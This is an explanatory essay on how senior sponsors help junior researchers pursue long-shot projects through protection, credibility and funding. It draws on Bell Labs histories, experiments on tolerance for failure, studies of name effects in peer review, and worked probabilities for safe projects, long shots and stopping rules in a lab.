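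The mathematician Claude Shannon, usually cited as an example of the freedom Bell Labs gave researchers, seems to have received that freedom as a reward. He built chess machines and rode a unicycle down the corridors without anyone stopping him, but Gilliam points out that most of these stories date from after 1948, when Shannon's theory of information had made him famous. Before then he had worked on wartime gunnery control, cryptography and telephone circuits, and applied colleagues often asked him for advice. When Shannon left for MIT in 1956, he wrote to his supervisor, Hendrik Bode, that his freedom had always seemed to him "something of a special favor". A junior with an unproven idea could not have expected the same treatment. Gilliam adds that Shannon achieved little with this freedom compared with what he had done before.

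### Steven Chu and the experiment his managers disliked

The physicist Steven Chu joined Bell Labs in 1978, at about 30, as one of roughly two dozen young scientists hired within two years. In *Steven Chu*, his biographical essay for the Nobel Foundation, he recalls that management funded him and shielded him from bureaucracy. His department head, Peter Eisenberger, told him to spend six months reading in the library and talking to people before deciding what to do. In a performance review a year later, Eisenberger told him not to be content with anything less than starting a new field. Chu replied that he would be happy to, but needed a hint about which field.

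Chu chose to measure the energy levels of positronium, an atom made of an electron and its antiparticle. Physicists had wanted a precise measurement since the atom's discovery, but positronium destroys itself in about 140 billionths of a second, and nobody could make many of the atoms at once. Twelve groups had already published failed attempts to detect its light. Chu's managers thought that the experiment was impossible and that he was ruining his career. After two years without results, they strongly suggested he give it up.

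Chu, who knew lasers, carried on with his colleague Allen Mills, who knew how to handle the antiparticles. They finally detected a signal from about four atoms per laser pulse. Two years later, with about 20 atoms per pulse, their test of the theory of how light and matter interact was among the most accurate of its kind.

Chu's managers did not believe in his project, but they let him continue. They steered him as hard as they could without giving an order, and he was able to refuse. He kept his salary and laboratory, and he became a department head in 1983. He also had more security than most juniors, because the University of California, Berkeley had already hired him as an assistant professor and given him leave to go to Bell Labs. At least at first, he had somewhere to go if things went badly. A junior with no other offer might have treated the same strong suggestion as an order.

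Arthur Ashkin, a colleague at the Holmdel site in New Jersey, had been less fortunate. He wanted to trap atoms with light, and his team had demonstrated the necessary force but then got stuck. Chu, who moved to Holmdel in the fall of 1983 and began talking to Ashkin, writes that management had stopped the work four years earlier. Rochester Review, the magazine of Chu's undergraduate university, reports only that progress had been slow and the research had stopped. The claim that managers ended the project therefore rests on Chu, who was working at another site at the time but knew Ashkin well afterward.

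During a snowstorm in 1984, Chu realized that the atoms would be much easier to trap if he first used lasers to make them extremely cold. He dropped most of his other experiments and began work with a postdoctoral researcher, Leo Hollberg, and a technician, Alex Cable. The project succeeded, and Chu shared the 1997 Nobel Prize in Physics for cooling and trapping atoms with light.

The managers had reasonable grounds for stopping the work. Ashkin's team had reached an impasse, and the solution was an idea that nobody there had yet had. A manager who stopped every project in that state would usually be right. But for about four years nobody at Bell Labs was trying to trap atoms, and the work resumed only when Ashkin happened to interest Chu, a department head who had the authority to change his own plans and assign two other people to the problem. A new hire in Chu's place might have had the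 same idea and been unable to use it.

### Unix on a borrowed computer

Bell Labs supported the early work on Unix, the ancestor of many modern operating systems, mainly by not stopping it. In March 1969, the company withdrew from Multics, an expensive joint project to let many people use one large computer at the same time. Ken Thompson, Dennis Ritchie and a few colleagues had enjoyed working on Multics and wanted to build a replacement.

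Ritchie and his colleagues spent 1969 asking Bell Labs for a computer. In *The Evolution of the Unix Time-sharing System*, Ritchie (1980) recalls that management never clearly refused the early proposals but never accepted them either. It did refuse the last and most complicated one, and William Baker, the vice president for research, was rumored to have said that Bell Labs didn't do business that way. Ritchie later thought his managers had a point, because the group had asked for a great deal of money for very few people with a vague plan. The managers had also just got out of a failed operating system project and out of running the local computer center, and they had reason to fear being drawn into either again.

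Meanwhile Thompson had written a game called Space Travel, which cost about $75 a time to play on the big computer. He looked for something cheaper and found a little-used PDP-7, a small machine that belonged to another department. He and Ritchie moved the game to it, and Thompson then used it to try out a file system that the group had designed on blackboards. By the beginning of 1970 they had a working operating system on the PDP-7. In *Finding a Machine*, by Wong and Knerr, Thompson recalls that the group's manager would not take over such machines even for free, because he would have had to pay for the floor space.

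In early 1970 the group asked again, this time for a new PDP-11 that cost about $65,000, roughly a tenth of the earlier requests. In return it promised a system for editing and formatting text. Sam Morgan, who ran computing research, turned this down too. But one member of the group, Lee McMahon, worked for a different director, Max Mathews, who bought the machine because his researchers in psychology and behavior were interested in text processing. Thompson remembers his own management as thoroughly embarrassed. Morgan insists there was nothing unusual about the purchase and that Mathews may simply have had more money that year.

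The group kept its promise in the second half of 1971, when three typists from the patent department prepared applications on the new system all day while the researchers tried to do their own work on the same fragile machine. After the patent department adopted Unix, management agreed to buy a larger computer.

Morgan described his approach as "selective enthusiasm". "I didn't stomp on them, but neither did I sign their order," he told Wong and Knerr. Thompson and Ritchie had protection but no funding beyond their salaries. Nobody moved them to other work while they spent months on a kind of project that the company had just abandoned. This was almost enough for two programmers who could borrow a computer, but it would have been useless to a chemist who needed a new laboratory.

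Morgan's justification was that if a manager wrongly discourages a strong idea, it will come back. Unix did come back, but with help from an idle PDP-7 and a second director with money to spend. A manager who relies on this rule never finds out about the good ideas that didn't return, so he can't learn that the rule is wrong. The safer lesson from Unix is that juniors are better off when more than one senior person can approve their projects.

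### What experiments and grants show about tolerating failure

People tell these stories because the projects worked. Testing whether protection generally helps requires comparing researchers who had it with similar researchers who didn't.

The economist Gustavo Manso used a theoretical model to work out when protection should help. In the model, a worker can use a familiar method, try a new one or do nothing, and can learn from an early failure. Suppose the familiar method works half the time, while the new method has a 35 percent chance of always working and otherwise never works. A worker with two attempts can try the new method first, then keep it if it works or return to the familiar one if it doesn't. This produces 1.025 successes on average, compared with 1 from using the familiar method twice, so the employer should want the worker to try the new method.

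If the employer dismisses anyone who fails on the first attempt, exploring produces 0.70 successes on average, compared with 0.75 for the familiar method. A worker paid for each success should therefore use the familiar method. But if the employer ignores the first attempt and pays only for success on the second, a worker who explores has a 67.5 percent chance of being paid, compared with 50 percent for one who doesn't. Manso concluded that the best way to encourage exploration is to tolerate early failure and reward later success. Tolerance alone is not enough, for the same reason that equal rewards fail in Gross and Bergstrom's model.

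Ederer and Manso (2013), in *Is Pay for Performance Detrimental to Innovation?*, tested this by having people run an imaginary lemonade stand on a computer for 20 periods. SmartCompany, a business news site, reports that 379 people took part. Participants chose a location, recipe, color and price, and saw their profits after each period. They began with a previous manager's strategy, which made a reasonable profit, but a quite different strategy in another location made much more. One group received a fixed wage, and another received half of its profits from all 20 periods. A third group received half of its profits from the last ten periods only, so early mistakes didn't reduce its pay.

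By the end, about four in five people in the third group were selling at the best location, compared with about three in five of those on a fixed wage and two in five of those paid for profits throughout. In a further test, the threat of dismissal for poor early results made people explore less, but a payment to those dismissed reduced this effect. A sponsor's promise of another position if the project fails offers a junior researcher similar protection.

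The experiment isolates the effect of the payment scheme because the researchers assigned people to groups at random. But doing badly at selling imaginary lemonade for an afternoon is very different from losing six years, and participants knew that a better strategy might be a few clicks away. A team led from Shanghai Jiao Tong University has set out to repeat the experiment. The AEA RCT Registry's *Replication of “Is Pay for Performance Detrimental to Innovation?”* gives April 2026 as the planned end date but lists the trial as ongoing, with no result.

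The best evidence from real science is *Incentives and Creativity* by Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso (2011), which compared two ways of funding American biologists. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), a private foundation, appoints scientists for five years, lets them change direction and is fairly forgiving at the first review. If scientists lose their appointment, HHMI reduces their funding gradually. The usual grants from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) support a defined project for about three to five years, and renewal depends heavily on results.

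Azoulay and colleagues compared 73 scientists whom HHMI appointed in the mid-1990s with 393 NIH-funded scientists who had won prestigious prizes early in their careers. They gave more weight to the prizewinners whose earlier records most resembled those of the HHMI scientists, and compared how each group's work changed. HHMI appointment was associated with a 39 percent increase in publications and a 96 percent increase in papers that reached the most cited 1 percent. The HHMI scientists also moved into new topics more often and produced about a third more papers that did worse than anything they had published before their appointment. One would expect more great successes and more flops if they were taking more risks. The pattern is harder to explain if HHMI had simply picked better scientists.

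It isn't proof, because HHMI chose its scientists carefully and may have seen promise that a publication record doesn't show. The appointment also brings generous funding and prestige, so patience may not be the only cause. Azoulay emphasized what researchers expect, telling MIT News, "The researcher has to believe that short-term failure will not be punished."

A larger problem for juniors is that HHMI investigators were already established scientists with their own laboratories. The study shows what happened when a funder protected the head of a laboratory, but it doesn't follow the students and postdoctoral researchers who did much of the work. A head with five years of security can be patient with a student whose project is failing, but can also take greater risks with students who will be looking for jobs in three years.

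### Was it the protection or the monopoly?

A skeptic could accept all of this and still doubt that protection explains Bell Labs' success. The laboratory hired exceptional people and had the backing of the largest company in the world. *What the Legendary Bell Labs Can Teach Us About Innovation* (Gertner, 2026) puts its budget in the early 1980s at $2 billion a year, about $7 billion in today's money. Bell Labs was also responsible for an enormous network that nobody had built before, which gave researchers a constant supply of problems and a place to use the answers. With those advantages, its researchers might have done great work under almost any management.

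The monopoly is certainly part of the explanation, because it helped managers protect researchers. They could wait for results because they knew AT&T would still be running the telephones in 20 years. Riordan notes that General Electric and IBM, which also did basic research and took the long view, had monopolies or near-monopolies of their own. This suggests that such patience is hard to maintain without a secure income. It doesn't show that the income would have produced the same discoveries if managers had demanded results every year.

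Hiring is a more serious rival explanation. During the Depression, Kelly had money when most universities and companies didn't, and he used it to recruit Shockley, Pierce and others. By one count, US industry had only four research openings for physicists in 1937. Kelly could take his pick, and his recruits would have been grateful even for a job with much less freedom. After the war, physicists had better alternatives, and Riordan argues that the freedom Kelly offered helped attract those who would otherwise have gone straight to universities. So protection may explain some of the later hiring, but it can't explain how Kelly got such good people in the 1930s.

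Events after 1984 help somewhat in separating these causes. The government broke up the monopoly that year, and AT&T had to compete. A few years later, Noll studied the effects for the National Science Foundation and found that research and development had so far kept its money and staff, though he worried about the future. But managers found it harder to justify work that might not pay off within several years, and in 1990 the vice president for research, Arno Penzias, reorganized the laboratory around shorter-term business needs. Some leading scientists left. One, the physicist Robert Dynes, said that doing really good research and leading your field had once been enough, but now the important measure was relevance to the company's business.

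Some of these very able researchers no longer wanted to stay once the laboratory, though still rich, became less willing to wait for results. This is evidence that protection mattered, at least to them. It can't show how much protection had contributed to the earlier discoveries, because competition changed the laboratory's purpose at the same time, and because talented researchers had been leaving for Silicon Valley since the 1950s, when they were still protected but could get rich elsewhere.

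## Credibility: what a senior name does for an unproven idea

Protection gives a junior time to finish a long shot, but other people still have to take the result seriously. *What's in a (Missing) Name?* (Simcoe and Waguespack, 2009) repeats a story the sociologist Robert Merton told about Lord Rayleigh, a physicist who won a Nobel Prize in 1904. Rayleigh's name somehow came off a manuscript, and a committee rejected it as the work of a crank. When the committee found out who had written the paper, it decided that the paper had merit.

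A senior sponsor can make a junior researcher's idea more credible. *Status spillovers* explains that people who can't easily tell how good something is usually go by signs they can see, such as affiliations and awards. A sponsor's name should therefore matter a great deal for long shots, which are hard to judge. The credibility still depends on the sponsor, who can lose standing if the idea turns out to be foolish and may not back the junior's next one.

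A senior name can get people to read the work, get it past reviewers, and help the junior researcher get another job. There are good experiments on the first two, but the evidence on careers is weaker.

### Getting read

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), a voluntary organization made up mostly of engineers, writes technical standards for the internet. Anyone can send it a proposal. In the early 2000s it received about 80 new or revised documents a week, averaging 23 pages each, so members had to choose what to read. Staff announced each proposal in an email with its title, authors and abstract. When staff were busy, usually just before a meeting, they sometimes typed "et al" instead of listing all the authors.

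Simcoe and Waguespack realized that this habit had created a natural experiment. They looked at proposals from 2000 to 2003 and treated an author as high-status if they had ever chaired one of the IETF's working groups, a job similar to editing a journal. Most of the proposals came from people writing on their own initiative. The IETF eventually published about 5.5 percent of these when no author had been a chair and the email listed everyone. Having a chair as an author raised the chance of publication by about 10 percentage points if the email showed the chair's name, but only about 3.4 if "et al" hid it. The visible name therefore accounted for about two thirds of the advantage. The published version of the study, *Status, Quality, and Attention* (2011), estimates that share at up to three quarters.

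Proposals submitted just before a meeting might have been hastier and received less attention, whoever wrote them. Simcoe and Waguespack allowed for this by subtracting the drop in publication that occurred when "et al" hid only lower-status names. Weaker proposals could also explain the result if staff mainly left out chairs who had contributed little, but the result held up when the researchers accounted for the chair's place in the author list. A bigger limitation is that "et al" hid a chair's name on only 127 of these proposals.

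The effect is surprisingly large, given that anyone could find the missing names on the proposal's front page. Simcoe and Waguespack think the names mattered because they attracted attention. Members discussed a proposal on more mailing lists when the email showed a chair's name, and discussion can help authors improve a draft. The names made no difference to proposals that working groups had more or less commissioned, which members were going to read anyway. A senior name therefore seems to help most with unsolicited work, which includes many juniors' long shots.

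The readers may have been sensible to go by names. Patents cited the chairs' published proposals about as often as other people's, which suggests that the IETF hadn't held chairs to a lower standard, though the results for academic papers were inconclusive. Simcoe and Waguespack tentatively conclude that readers could learn something about quality from a name. But readers who go by names will still miss some good ideas from people with no record. A sponsor can correct that mistake, but only by examining the idea before vouching for it.

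Sometimes a junior researcher can't reach readers until someone vouches for them. arXiv, the server where many scientists post papers before peer review, used to let most newcomers in if they had an email address from a research institution. In December 2025 it began requiring first-time authors in mathematics to get a personal endorsement from an established author, and in January 2026 it extended the rule to all subjects. Wang (2026), in *The Hidden Costs of Gatekeeping in Open Science*, estimates that the number of newcomers, relative to all submissions, then fell by about 13 percent overall, by 21 percent in computer science, and by nearly half in economics and quantitative biology.

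Wang argues that arXiv's endorsement rule did the most harm in fields where researchers have few co-authors, because newcomers there know fewer people who could endorse them. But mathematicians have even fewer co-authors than economists on Wang's measure, and the number of newcomers in mathematics fell by only about 6 percent. Wang also suggests that excluded biologists moved to another server, bioRxiv, where submissions rose from about 178 to 202 a day. That can explain only a little of the rise, since arXiv's quantitative biology section lost fewer than two newcomers a day. arXiv introduced the rule to keep out poor submissions, and Wang did not measure the quality of the missing papers, so the fall may be partly what arXiv wanted. Even so, the rule adds an obstacle for juniors who know nobody in the field.

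### Getting past reviewers

*Nobel and novice* (Huber, Inoua and colleagues, 2022) provides the clearest evidence that names affect reviewers. The experiment used a finance paper that two of the team, Vernon Smith and Sabiou Inoua, had written together at Chapman University. Smith had won the Nobel Memorial Prize in Economic Sciences and had about 54,000 citations, while Inoua was an early-career researcher with 42. The editor of a finance journal invited more than 3,300 researchers to review the paper. Each saw a version that named only Smith, only Inoua, or neither.

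The main comparison covers 313 reviewers whose invitations had named no author, so the names couldn't affect who agreed to take part.

| Name on the paper | Reviewers recommending rejection | Reviewers recommending acceptance or minor changes |
|---|---|---|
| Inoua | 65% | 10% |
| None | 48% | 24% |
| Smith | 23% | 59% |

Avoiding rejection at this stage matters a lot, because the journal had previously published 93 percent of the papers it sent back for revision. Reviewers who saw Smith's name also rated the same paper higher for the novelty of its information and for how well the data supported its conclusions.

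In the other groups, the invitation named an author. Among researchers who replied, 38.5 percent agreed to review the paper when the invitation named Smith, compared with 28.5 percent when it named Inoua. Those who agreed knowing that Inoua was the author judged the paper less harshly than those who saw his name only later. This partly offset his disadvantage, and the remaining gap with anonymous review was no longer statistically significant, though Smith's advantage remained large.

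Selection is not much of a worry here, because everyone judged the same paper and the experimenters controlled which name each person saw. But the experiment used only one paper at one journal, and few sponsors are as famous as Smith. Nobody saw both names together, so the experiment doesn't show how much Inoua would gain from having Smith as a visible co-author. That comparison would have been useful, because *Pandora's Box* describes Inoua as Smith's former doctoral student, which would make them much like a sponsor and a junior.

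A prestigious institution may help less than a famous person does. Nielsen, Baker and colleagues (2021), in *Weak evidence of country- and institution-related status bias in the peer review*, had 4,147 scientists in six disciplines rate abstracts that appeared to come from different countries and universities. They found only weak evidence that either affected the ratings. But *The present and future of peer review* describes a computing conference where reviewers who could see names and affiliations favored top universities and companies as well as famous authors. Affiliation may influence reviewers in some fields and not in others, but a junior researcher shouldn't assume that a well-known institution can replace a well-known sponsor.

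Anonymous review removes both the junior's disadvantage and the sponsor's help. In Huber and colleagues' experiment, the rejection rate was 65 percent with Inoua's name on the paper, 48 percent with no name, and 23 percent with Smith's. Well-known authors seem to understand that their names help. *Nudging science towards fairer evaluations* studied 156,015 submissions to physics journals that encouraged anonymity without requiring it, and found that more prestigious first authors were less likely to hide their names.

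### Getting the next post

In 2018, Sekara and colleagues described a "chaperone effect" in scientific publishing. According to the summary by Li, Aste and colleagues in *Early coauthorship with top scientists predicts success in academic careers* (2019), scientists were far more likely to publish in a leading journal as the last, usually senior, author if they had already published there as a junior author. The chaperone is the experienced author who brought them in the first time.

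The chaperone's reputation may have little to do with this. A junior who publishes in a leading journal may learn what its editors want, and probably works in a well-equipped laboratory. They may also have got into that laboratory because they were already unusually able. When the former junior becomes senior author, the chaperone no longer holds that position on the paper, so the former junior must be relying at least partly on something they took with them, such as skill, contacts or a reputation of their own. *Taking census of physics* (2019) used a simpler measure, the share of physicists whose first paper in a subfield had a co-author who had already published there. This measure doesn't show whether the newcomers needed that co-author.

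Li and colleagues followed 22,601 researchers in cell biology, chemistry, neuroscience and physics and asked which of them had written a paper in their first three years with a top scientist, meaning someone among the most cited 5 percent in the discipline. The difference in later success between those who had and those who hadn't was greatest for juniors who didn't stand out in their number of papers, their citations or the prestige of their institution. Twenty years into their careers, 27.2 percent of those who had written with a top scientist had become top scientists themselves, compared with 15.7 percent of those who hadn't.

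The study then paired juniors with similar early records, where only one in each pair had a top co-author. Among 1,362 pairs in physics, the papers that the juniors with top co-authors wrote after their first three years drew an average of 343 citations by year 20, compared with 249 for the others. The juniors with top co-authors also wrote more often with other top scientists later on, which may be how the advantage lasted.

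Li and colleagues admit that they can't rule out that top scientists attract the best students. Two juniors with three papers each may look identical in a database even though a professor who has met both would immediately prefer one. Li and colleagues still think the collaboration itself is the more likely cause. Their results for juniors with modest records fit that view, but a good judge of talent would also pick out the promising ones among them.

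The study measured how juniors fare after publishing a paper with a top scientist, so it can't show how they fare after agreeing to a risky joint project. A junior who spent those three years on a famous professor's long shot and had nothing to publish would have counted as someone without a top co-author. The study also included only people who kept publishing for at least 20 years, so it left out anyone who quit after a failed project.

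Krauss, Danús and Sales-Pardo (2023), in *Early-career factors largely determine the future impact of prominent researchers*, found that over 95 percent of prominent researchers had at least one of four early advantages, one of which was writing with other prominent researchers. But they studied people who had already succeeded, so their figures don't show how many others had the same advantages and did not become prominent.

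### Who gets the credit

In 1968 Merton named the "Matthew effect", in which eminent scientists get too much credit for their work and unknown ones get too little for comparable work. The name comes from a verse in the Gospel of Matthew about those who have much being given more. Readers of a joint paper tend to credit the author they have already heard of, so a senior researcher's name can get the paper read but leave the junior author with less recognition for having written it.

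Suppose a doctoral student spends four years on a method that most people expected to fail, and it works. She did nearly all the work, while her famous supervisor suggested the problem and defended it. They send the paper to a journal that rejects anything either of its two reviewers wants to reject. If reviewers behave as they did in *Nobel and novice*, the paper has about a 12 percent chance of getting past both reviewers under her name alone (0.35 × 0.35). If they treat a joint paper as the famous author's, adding her supervisor's name raises that chance to about 60 percent (0.77 × 0.77).

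The paper is five times as likely to get through with the supervisor's name on it. If the junior researcher cares only about her expected credit from this submission, she gains from sharing the paper as long as readers give her more than a fifth of the credit. This estimate of the name's effect is generous because it assumes that the supervisor is as famous as Smith and that reviewers completely ignore the junior researcher's name. With a less famous supervisor, she would need a larger share of the credit to gain. If the review is anonymous, her chance is about 27 percent with or without the supervisor, so the name is worth sharing credit for only if it brings her more readers after publication.

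In this example, the supervisor loses almost nothing and gets another success, along with much of the credit for the idea. The student gets a publication she might not otherwise have had, but a hiring committee may wonder what she could do alone. That doubt needn't ruin her career, since juniors with top co-authors in Li and colleagues' study did better on average than their peers. It is most likely to hurt her if she wants a job leading her own research, because the committee then needs to know who had the ideas.

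If the method doesn't work and there is nothing to publish, the student has no paper with the supervisor's name on it. She has to explain how she spent four years, while the supervisor has other publications and most people never hear about the project. People who know the supervisor was involved may still blame the student, as readers seem to blame the less established author of a retracted paper.

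A supervisor who tells colleagues that a project is promising also takes a risk, because if it fails, those colleagues may pay less attention to the supervisor's next recommendation. The supervisor can reduce this risk by saying from the start that the project will probably fail but is worth trying. A failure then doesn't show bad judgment, and the supervisor can more easily say afterward that the student did good work.

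### What sponsors can do about credit

A sponsor can stay off the paper so that readers can't credit a famous author instead of the junior, but reviewers who can see names will then judge it by the junior's name. Staying off doesn't hurt the paper in anonymous review. The sponsor can still mention the paper in talks or send it to colleagues, and the IETF study suggests that such attention is valuable. But staying off is honest only if the sponsor hasn't contributed enough to be an author. A professor who worked out half of a proof should be named as an author, because readers would otherwise misjudge what the junior can do.

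Sponsors more often put the junior first and themselves last. *Ahead of others in the authorship order* reports that many academics follow an informal rule that juniors go first. This helps the junior because people often refer to a paper by its first author, and *Perceptions of Scholars in the Field of Economics on Co-Authorship Associations* points out that some landmark studies are known that way. But readers who know what last place usually means may still assume that the sponsor had the idea. In fields that list authors alphabetically, the order doesn't show who did what.

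A sponsor may be able to help a paper with reviewers and still leave first authorship to the junior. Huber and colleagues note that some journals, when inviting reviewers, name only the corresponding author, who handles letters about the paper. If the sponsor takes that role, reviewers see the famous name first, while people who later cite the paper use the junior's. But questions about the work then go to the sponsor, and answering them would have helped the junior become known.

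Of these remedies, only a letter of recommendation also works when a project fails. In it, the sponsor can explain whose idea the project was, what the junior did and why the project failed. But a letter reaches only a few readers and doesn't help get a paper read or accepted. It also depends on the sponsor being candid. If a sponsor describes all ten of their juniors as brilliant and unlucky, a hiring committee has no reason to believe it about any of them.

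A junior researcher can also settle who deserves credit by doing good work without the sponsor. Among the future prizewinners' students, those who had moved to different topics did best. The sponsor can make independent work easier by agreeing early on which part of the project the junior may take with them. The sponsor then gives up the follow-up papers on that part, which may be the easiest to write once the long shot has succeeded.

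## Funding: the lab head's portfolio of student projects

Even with a patient and well-known sponsor, a junior needs a salary. In university science, the salaries of doctoral students and postdoctoral researchers usually come from the laboratory head's grants, so the head has a large say in who can try a long shot and for how long. To limit the risk, some heads also give each junior a safe project. This makes the junior much less likely to leave with no results, but it takes time from the long shot, and the head may not want the balance that would suit the junior best.

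### How a lab head comes to hold a portfolio

A university gives a lab head space, and the head finds the money and people to fill it. Shibayama, Baba and Walsh (2013), in *Adaptating Organization in Science*, liken the head to the president of a start-up company. Heads in molecular biology often stop doing experiments and leave them to the lab's members. They write grant applications, recruit people and choose questions instead.

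In biology, cells and mice need attention every day and a single experiment can take months, so one person can manage only one or two projects. A lab head who wants to pursue ten questions has to employ several people, and so ends up with a portfolio of projects. Shibayama and colleagues cite the sociologist Karin Knorr-Cetina's finding that lab heads mix challenging projects with less novel ones that will probably work, so that the laboratory keeps producing something.

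The lab head is usually the last author on the lab's papers, and funders look at those papers when they decide on the next grant. Funders don't see the projects that produced nothing, so a head with ten students can look very successful if three of them do well. Each student, however, has only their own papers to show an employer.

### A safe project alongside the long shot

Thea Tlsty, a cancer researcher at the University of California, San Francisco, said in an interview that she gives each of her postdoctoral researchers two projects (Osório 2019, *Thea Tlsty*). The "bread-and-butter" project uses technology that already works and will produce a publishable finding if done properly. A couple of months after arriving, the researcher usually starts a "nose" project, so called because they follow their nose. They normally come up with the question themselves, discuss it with Tlsty and design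 a way to answer it. Nose projects are typically risky, and she thinks they teach people how to lead a field.

In *Safety projects*, the biologist Claus Wilke gives examples of work that is almost guaranteed to produce a paper. A student can repeat an earlier study with a larger sample, compare competing methods, or review the literature. They can also write up a method or software they developed for an experiment that didn't work out. This last is particularly useful after a failed long shot because the student has already done much of the work.

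Wilke recommends a mixture of risky and safe projects, but he most often sees safe projects used to rescue students who reach their fourth or fifth year with nothing finished and need to graduate within a year. Tlsty's arrangement addresses that danger before students reach this point.

Uri Alon (2009), in *How To Choose a Good Scientific Problem*, also advises starting with something easy. He plots problems by feasibility and by interest, meaning how much the project would add to knowledge, and discards any problem that another beats on both counts. Among the remaining problems, the more interesting ones are less feasible, and the right choice depends on the researcher's career stage. A new doctoral student should start with an easy problem to get some quick encouragement, and the second problem can be more interesting. Postdoctoral researchers need problems that are both feasible and interesting,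 because they have little time.

Alon measures feasibility partly by how long a project should take. This works well for large, difficult projects, but it can make a six-month long shot look feasible when it will probably fail. A student choosing a project needs to know both how long it will take and how likely it is to work.

Michael Fischbach, a bioengineer who teaches a course on choosing problems, warns students in Stanford News' *How to pick* (2024) against choosing a problem just because it is easy, and says nothing worth doing is sure to succeed. He wants them to be open about what could go wrong, which makes it easier to persuade other people that the risk is worth taking. Writing down the odds at the start would also help a sponsor explain a later failure.

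### What the safe project buys and what it costs

Suppose a lab head has ten students, each with five years of funding and a long shot that has a 10 percent chance of success. For simplicity, suppose also that this chance builds up evenly, at two percentage points per year of work, and that a failed long shot produces nothing publishable. If the students work only on their long shots, each has a 90 percent chance of leaving with nothing publishable, while the head, as before, has about a 65 percent chance of at least one success.

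If each student also has a safe project that takes 18 months and has an 80 percent chance of producing a paper, three and a half years remain for the long shot, and its chance of success falls from 10 to 7 percent. The student leaves with nothing only if both projects fail, which has a probability of 0.93 × 0.20, or about 19 percent. On average, about two of the ten students would leave with nothing, compared with nine before.

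This lowers the laboratory's chance of at least one successful long shot from 65 to 52 percent. The student spends 30 percent less time on the long shot, which on these assumptions makes it 30 percent less likely to succeed. The real drop could be larger. If a project needs four years of work before it can succeed, a student with three and a half years has no chance.

The benefit depends heavily on how safe the safe project is. If it produces a paper only 60 percent of the time, the student's chance of leaving with nothing is 37 percent. Alon warns that problems that look easy are often hard, and that a project that seems doable in months typically takes years. If the safe project takes two and a half years instead of 18 months, only half of the student's five years remains for the long shot. The calculation also assumes that the two projects fail independently, but a student with poor training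 or an absent supervisor might well fail at both.

On these figures the order of the projects makes no difference, but in practice doing the safe one first gives the student time to recover if it goes wrong. The student also learns the laboratory's techniques before attempting something harder. But the long shot then gets only the time that is left, and one easy paper often leads to another.

Salvaging something from a failed long shot takes much less time. If three in ten failures yield a method the student can write up, the student's chance of leaving with nothing falls from 19 to 13 percent.

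### When to stop

Neither Alon nor Fischbach sets a deadline for abandoning a project. Alon's best-known rule is that new members of his laboratory may not commit to a problem until they have spent three months reading, talking and planning. Once they start, he expects them to reach a stage he calls "the cloud", when experiments stop working and every assumption seems wrong. The student may then notice a different problem in the material they already have. If it is more interesting and more feasible than the original, Alon thinks the student can switch to it. He regards supporting students through this stage as the mentor's job.

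Fischbach likewise expects plans to change. He says people choose a set of possible paths and can usually move to another when one is blocked. He recommends stepping back from daily work every so often to check whether the plan still makes sense.

This is good advice for a student who has found something better to do. It is less helpful for one who is still stuck after two years, because it doesn't force the student and the lab head to discuss giving up, as a stopping date would.

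In the example, suppose each student drops the long shot if it hasn't worked after two years and spends the remaining 18 months on a second safe project. The chance that a student leaves with nothing, because the long shot and both safe projects fail, is now about 4 percent. But each long shot's chance of success falls to 4 percent, and the laboratory's chance of at least one long-shot success falls to 34 percent.

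A strict date stops promising projects as well as hopeless ones. The student and head could instead agree in advance on a result that the project should have produced by then, such as a detectable signal or a proof of a simpler case. Suppose every project that would succeed in the remaining time passes this test, and half of those that would fail don't. Then the only students who stop are ones whose projects would have failed, and they can do a second safe project instead.

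| Plan for each student | Student's chance of leaving with nothing | Student's chance of a successful long shot | Chance of at least one success among ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long shot only | 90% | 10% | 65% |
| Safe project, then long shot | 19% | 7% | 52% |
| The same, but always stop the long shot after two years | 4% | 4% | 34% |
| The same, but stop after two years only if it fails the test | 11% | 7% | 52% |

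Real tests make mistakes, and if this one also stops a third of the projects that would have succeeded later, the laboratory's chance of a success drops to 46 percent. That is still better for the laboratory than stopping everybody at two years, but it leaves more students with nothing.

Steven Chu's positronium experiment succeeded after his managers had urged him to drop it, and a stopping date could have ended it too early. But Chu had a salary and another post to go to. A student with 18 months of funding left and no paper has a much better reason to stop, even if the project is equally promising.

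### What studies of laboratories have found

Research on laboratories has focused more on who works together and who makes the decisions than on how many projects each student has. Packalen and Bhattacharya's finding in favor of pairing a young first author with an experienced last author depends on how they measured new ideas, which Physics Today's *Young scientists more likely to create and adopt innovative ideas* (2015) explains. A computer program searched the titles and abstracts of biomedical papers for common one- to three-word phrases and checked when each first appeared. Papers that used recent phrases counted as more innovative, and scientists were most likely to write them in the first 10 to 15 years of their careers.

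The result supports the pairing, but it can't show whether a portfolio of student projects is a good way to organize risk. A failed long shot usually leaves no paper, so it never enters the database.

Packalen and Bhattacharya conclude that the work of young researchers deserves funding. That funding needn't go through a lab head. A more recent study, described in the University of Chicago's *New research shows scientific innovation narrows as scientists age*, recommends "flat" collaborations between generations, in which the senior doesn't rank far above the junior, and more grants led by early-career researchers.

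Sotaro Shibayama and colleagues have studied how much control lab heads keep in Japanese life-science laboratories. For the 2013 paper, they interviewed 30 researchers and surveyed 396 heads of biology laboratories. Many interviewees distinguished laboratories that treat students like factory workers, where some heads even keep attendance records, from those where students learn to be researchers. One head let members choose topics that seemed likely to fail, partly in the hope of a lucky discovery and partly because nobody gets through such laborious experiments without wanting to. The survey suggested that sharing tasks between heads and members works better in basic research, where results are hard to predict, and that a stricter division of labor suits applied research. Long shots are usually closer to basic research.

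*Sustainable development of science and scientists* (Shibayama, 2019), a study of 162 professors and 791 of their doctoral students, gives the clearest evidence of a conflict between professors' interests and their students'. Students with more autonomy performed worse in the short term but better in the long term. The weaker early performance hurts the professor, who generally gets none of the later benefit and so has a reason to give students less freedom than would be good for them. Former students' work or reputation can benefit a professor, but Shibayama found that this typically happens when the students had explored little during their training. Professors therefore have the least incentive to support the students who might do the most original work.

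Freedom also seems to affect whether students learn creativity from their professor. Wang and Shibayama (2022), in *Mentorship and creativity*, studied 143 professors and 685 of their students, and measured creativity by the share of a person's papers that were novel. Students of more creative professors were not significantly more creative during the doctorate. They were more creative once they held faculty posts, but only if they had been free to plan their own research or to explore topics beyond the professor's main expertise. A lab head who judges this freedom by what students publish before they leave will therefore miss much of its value.

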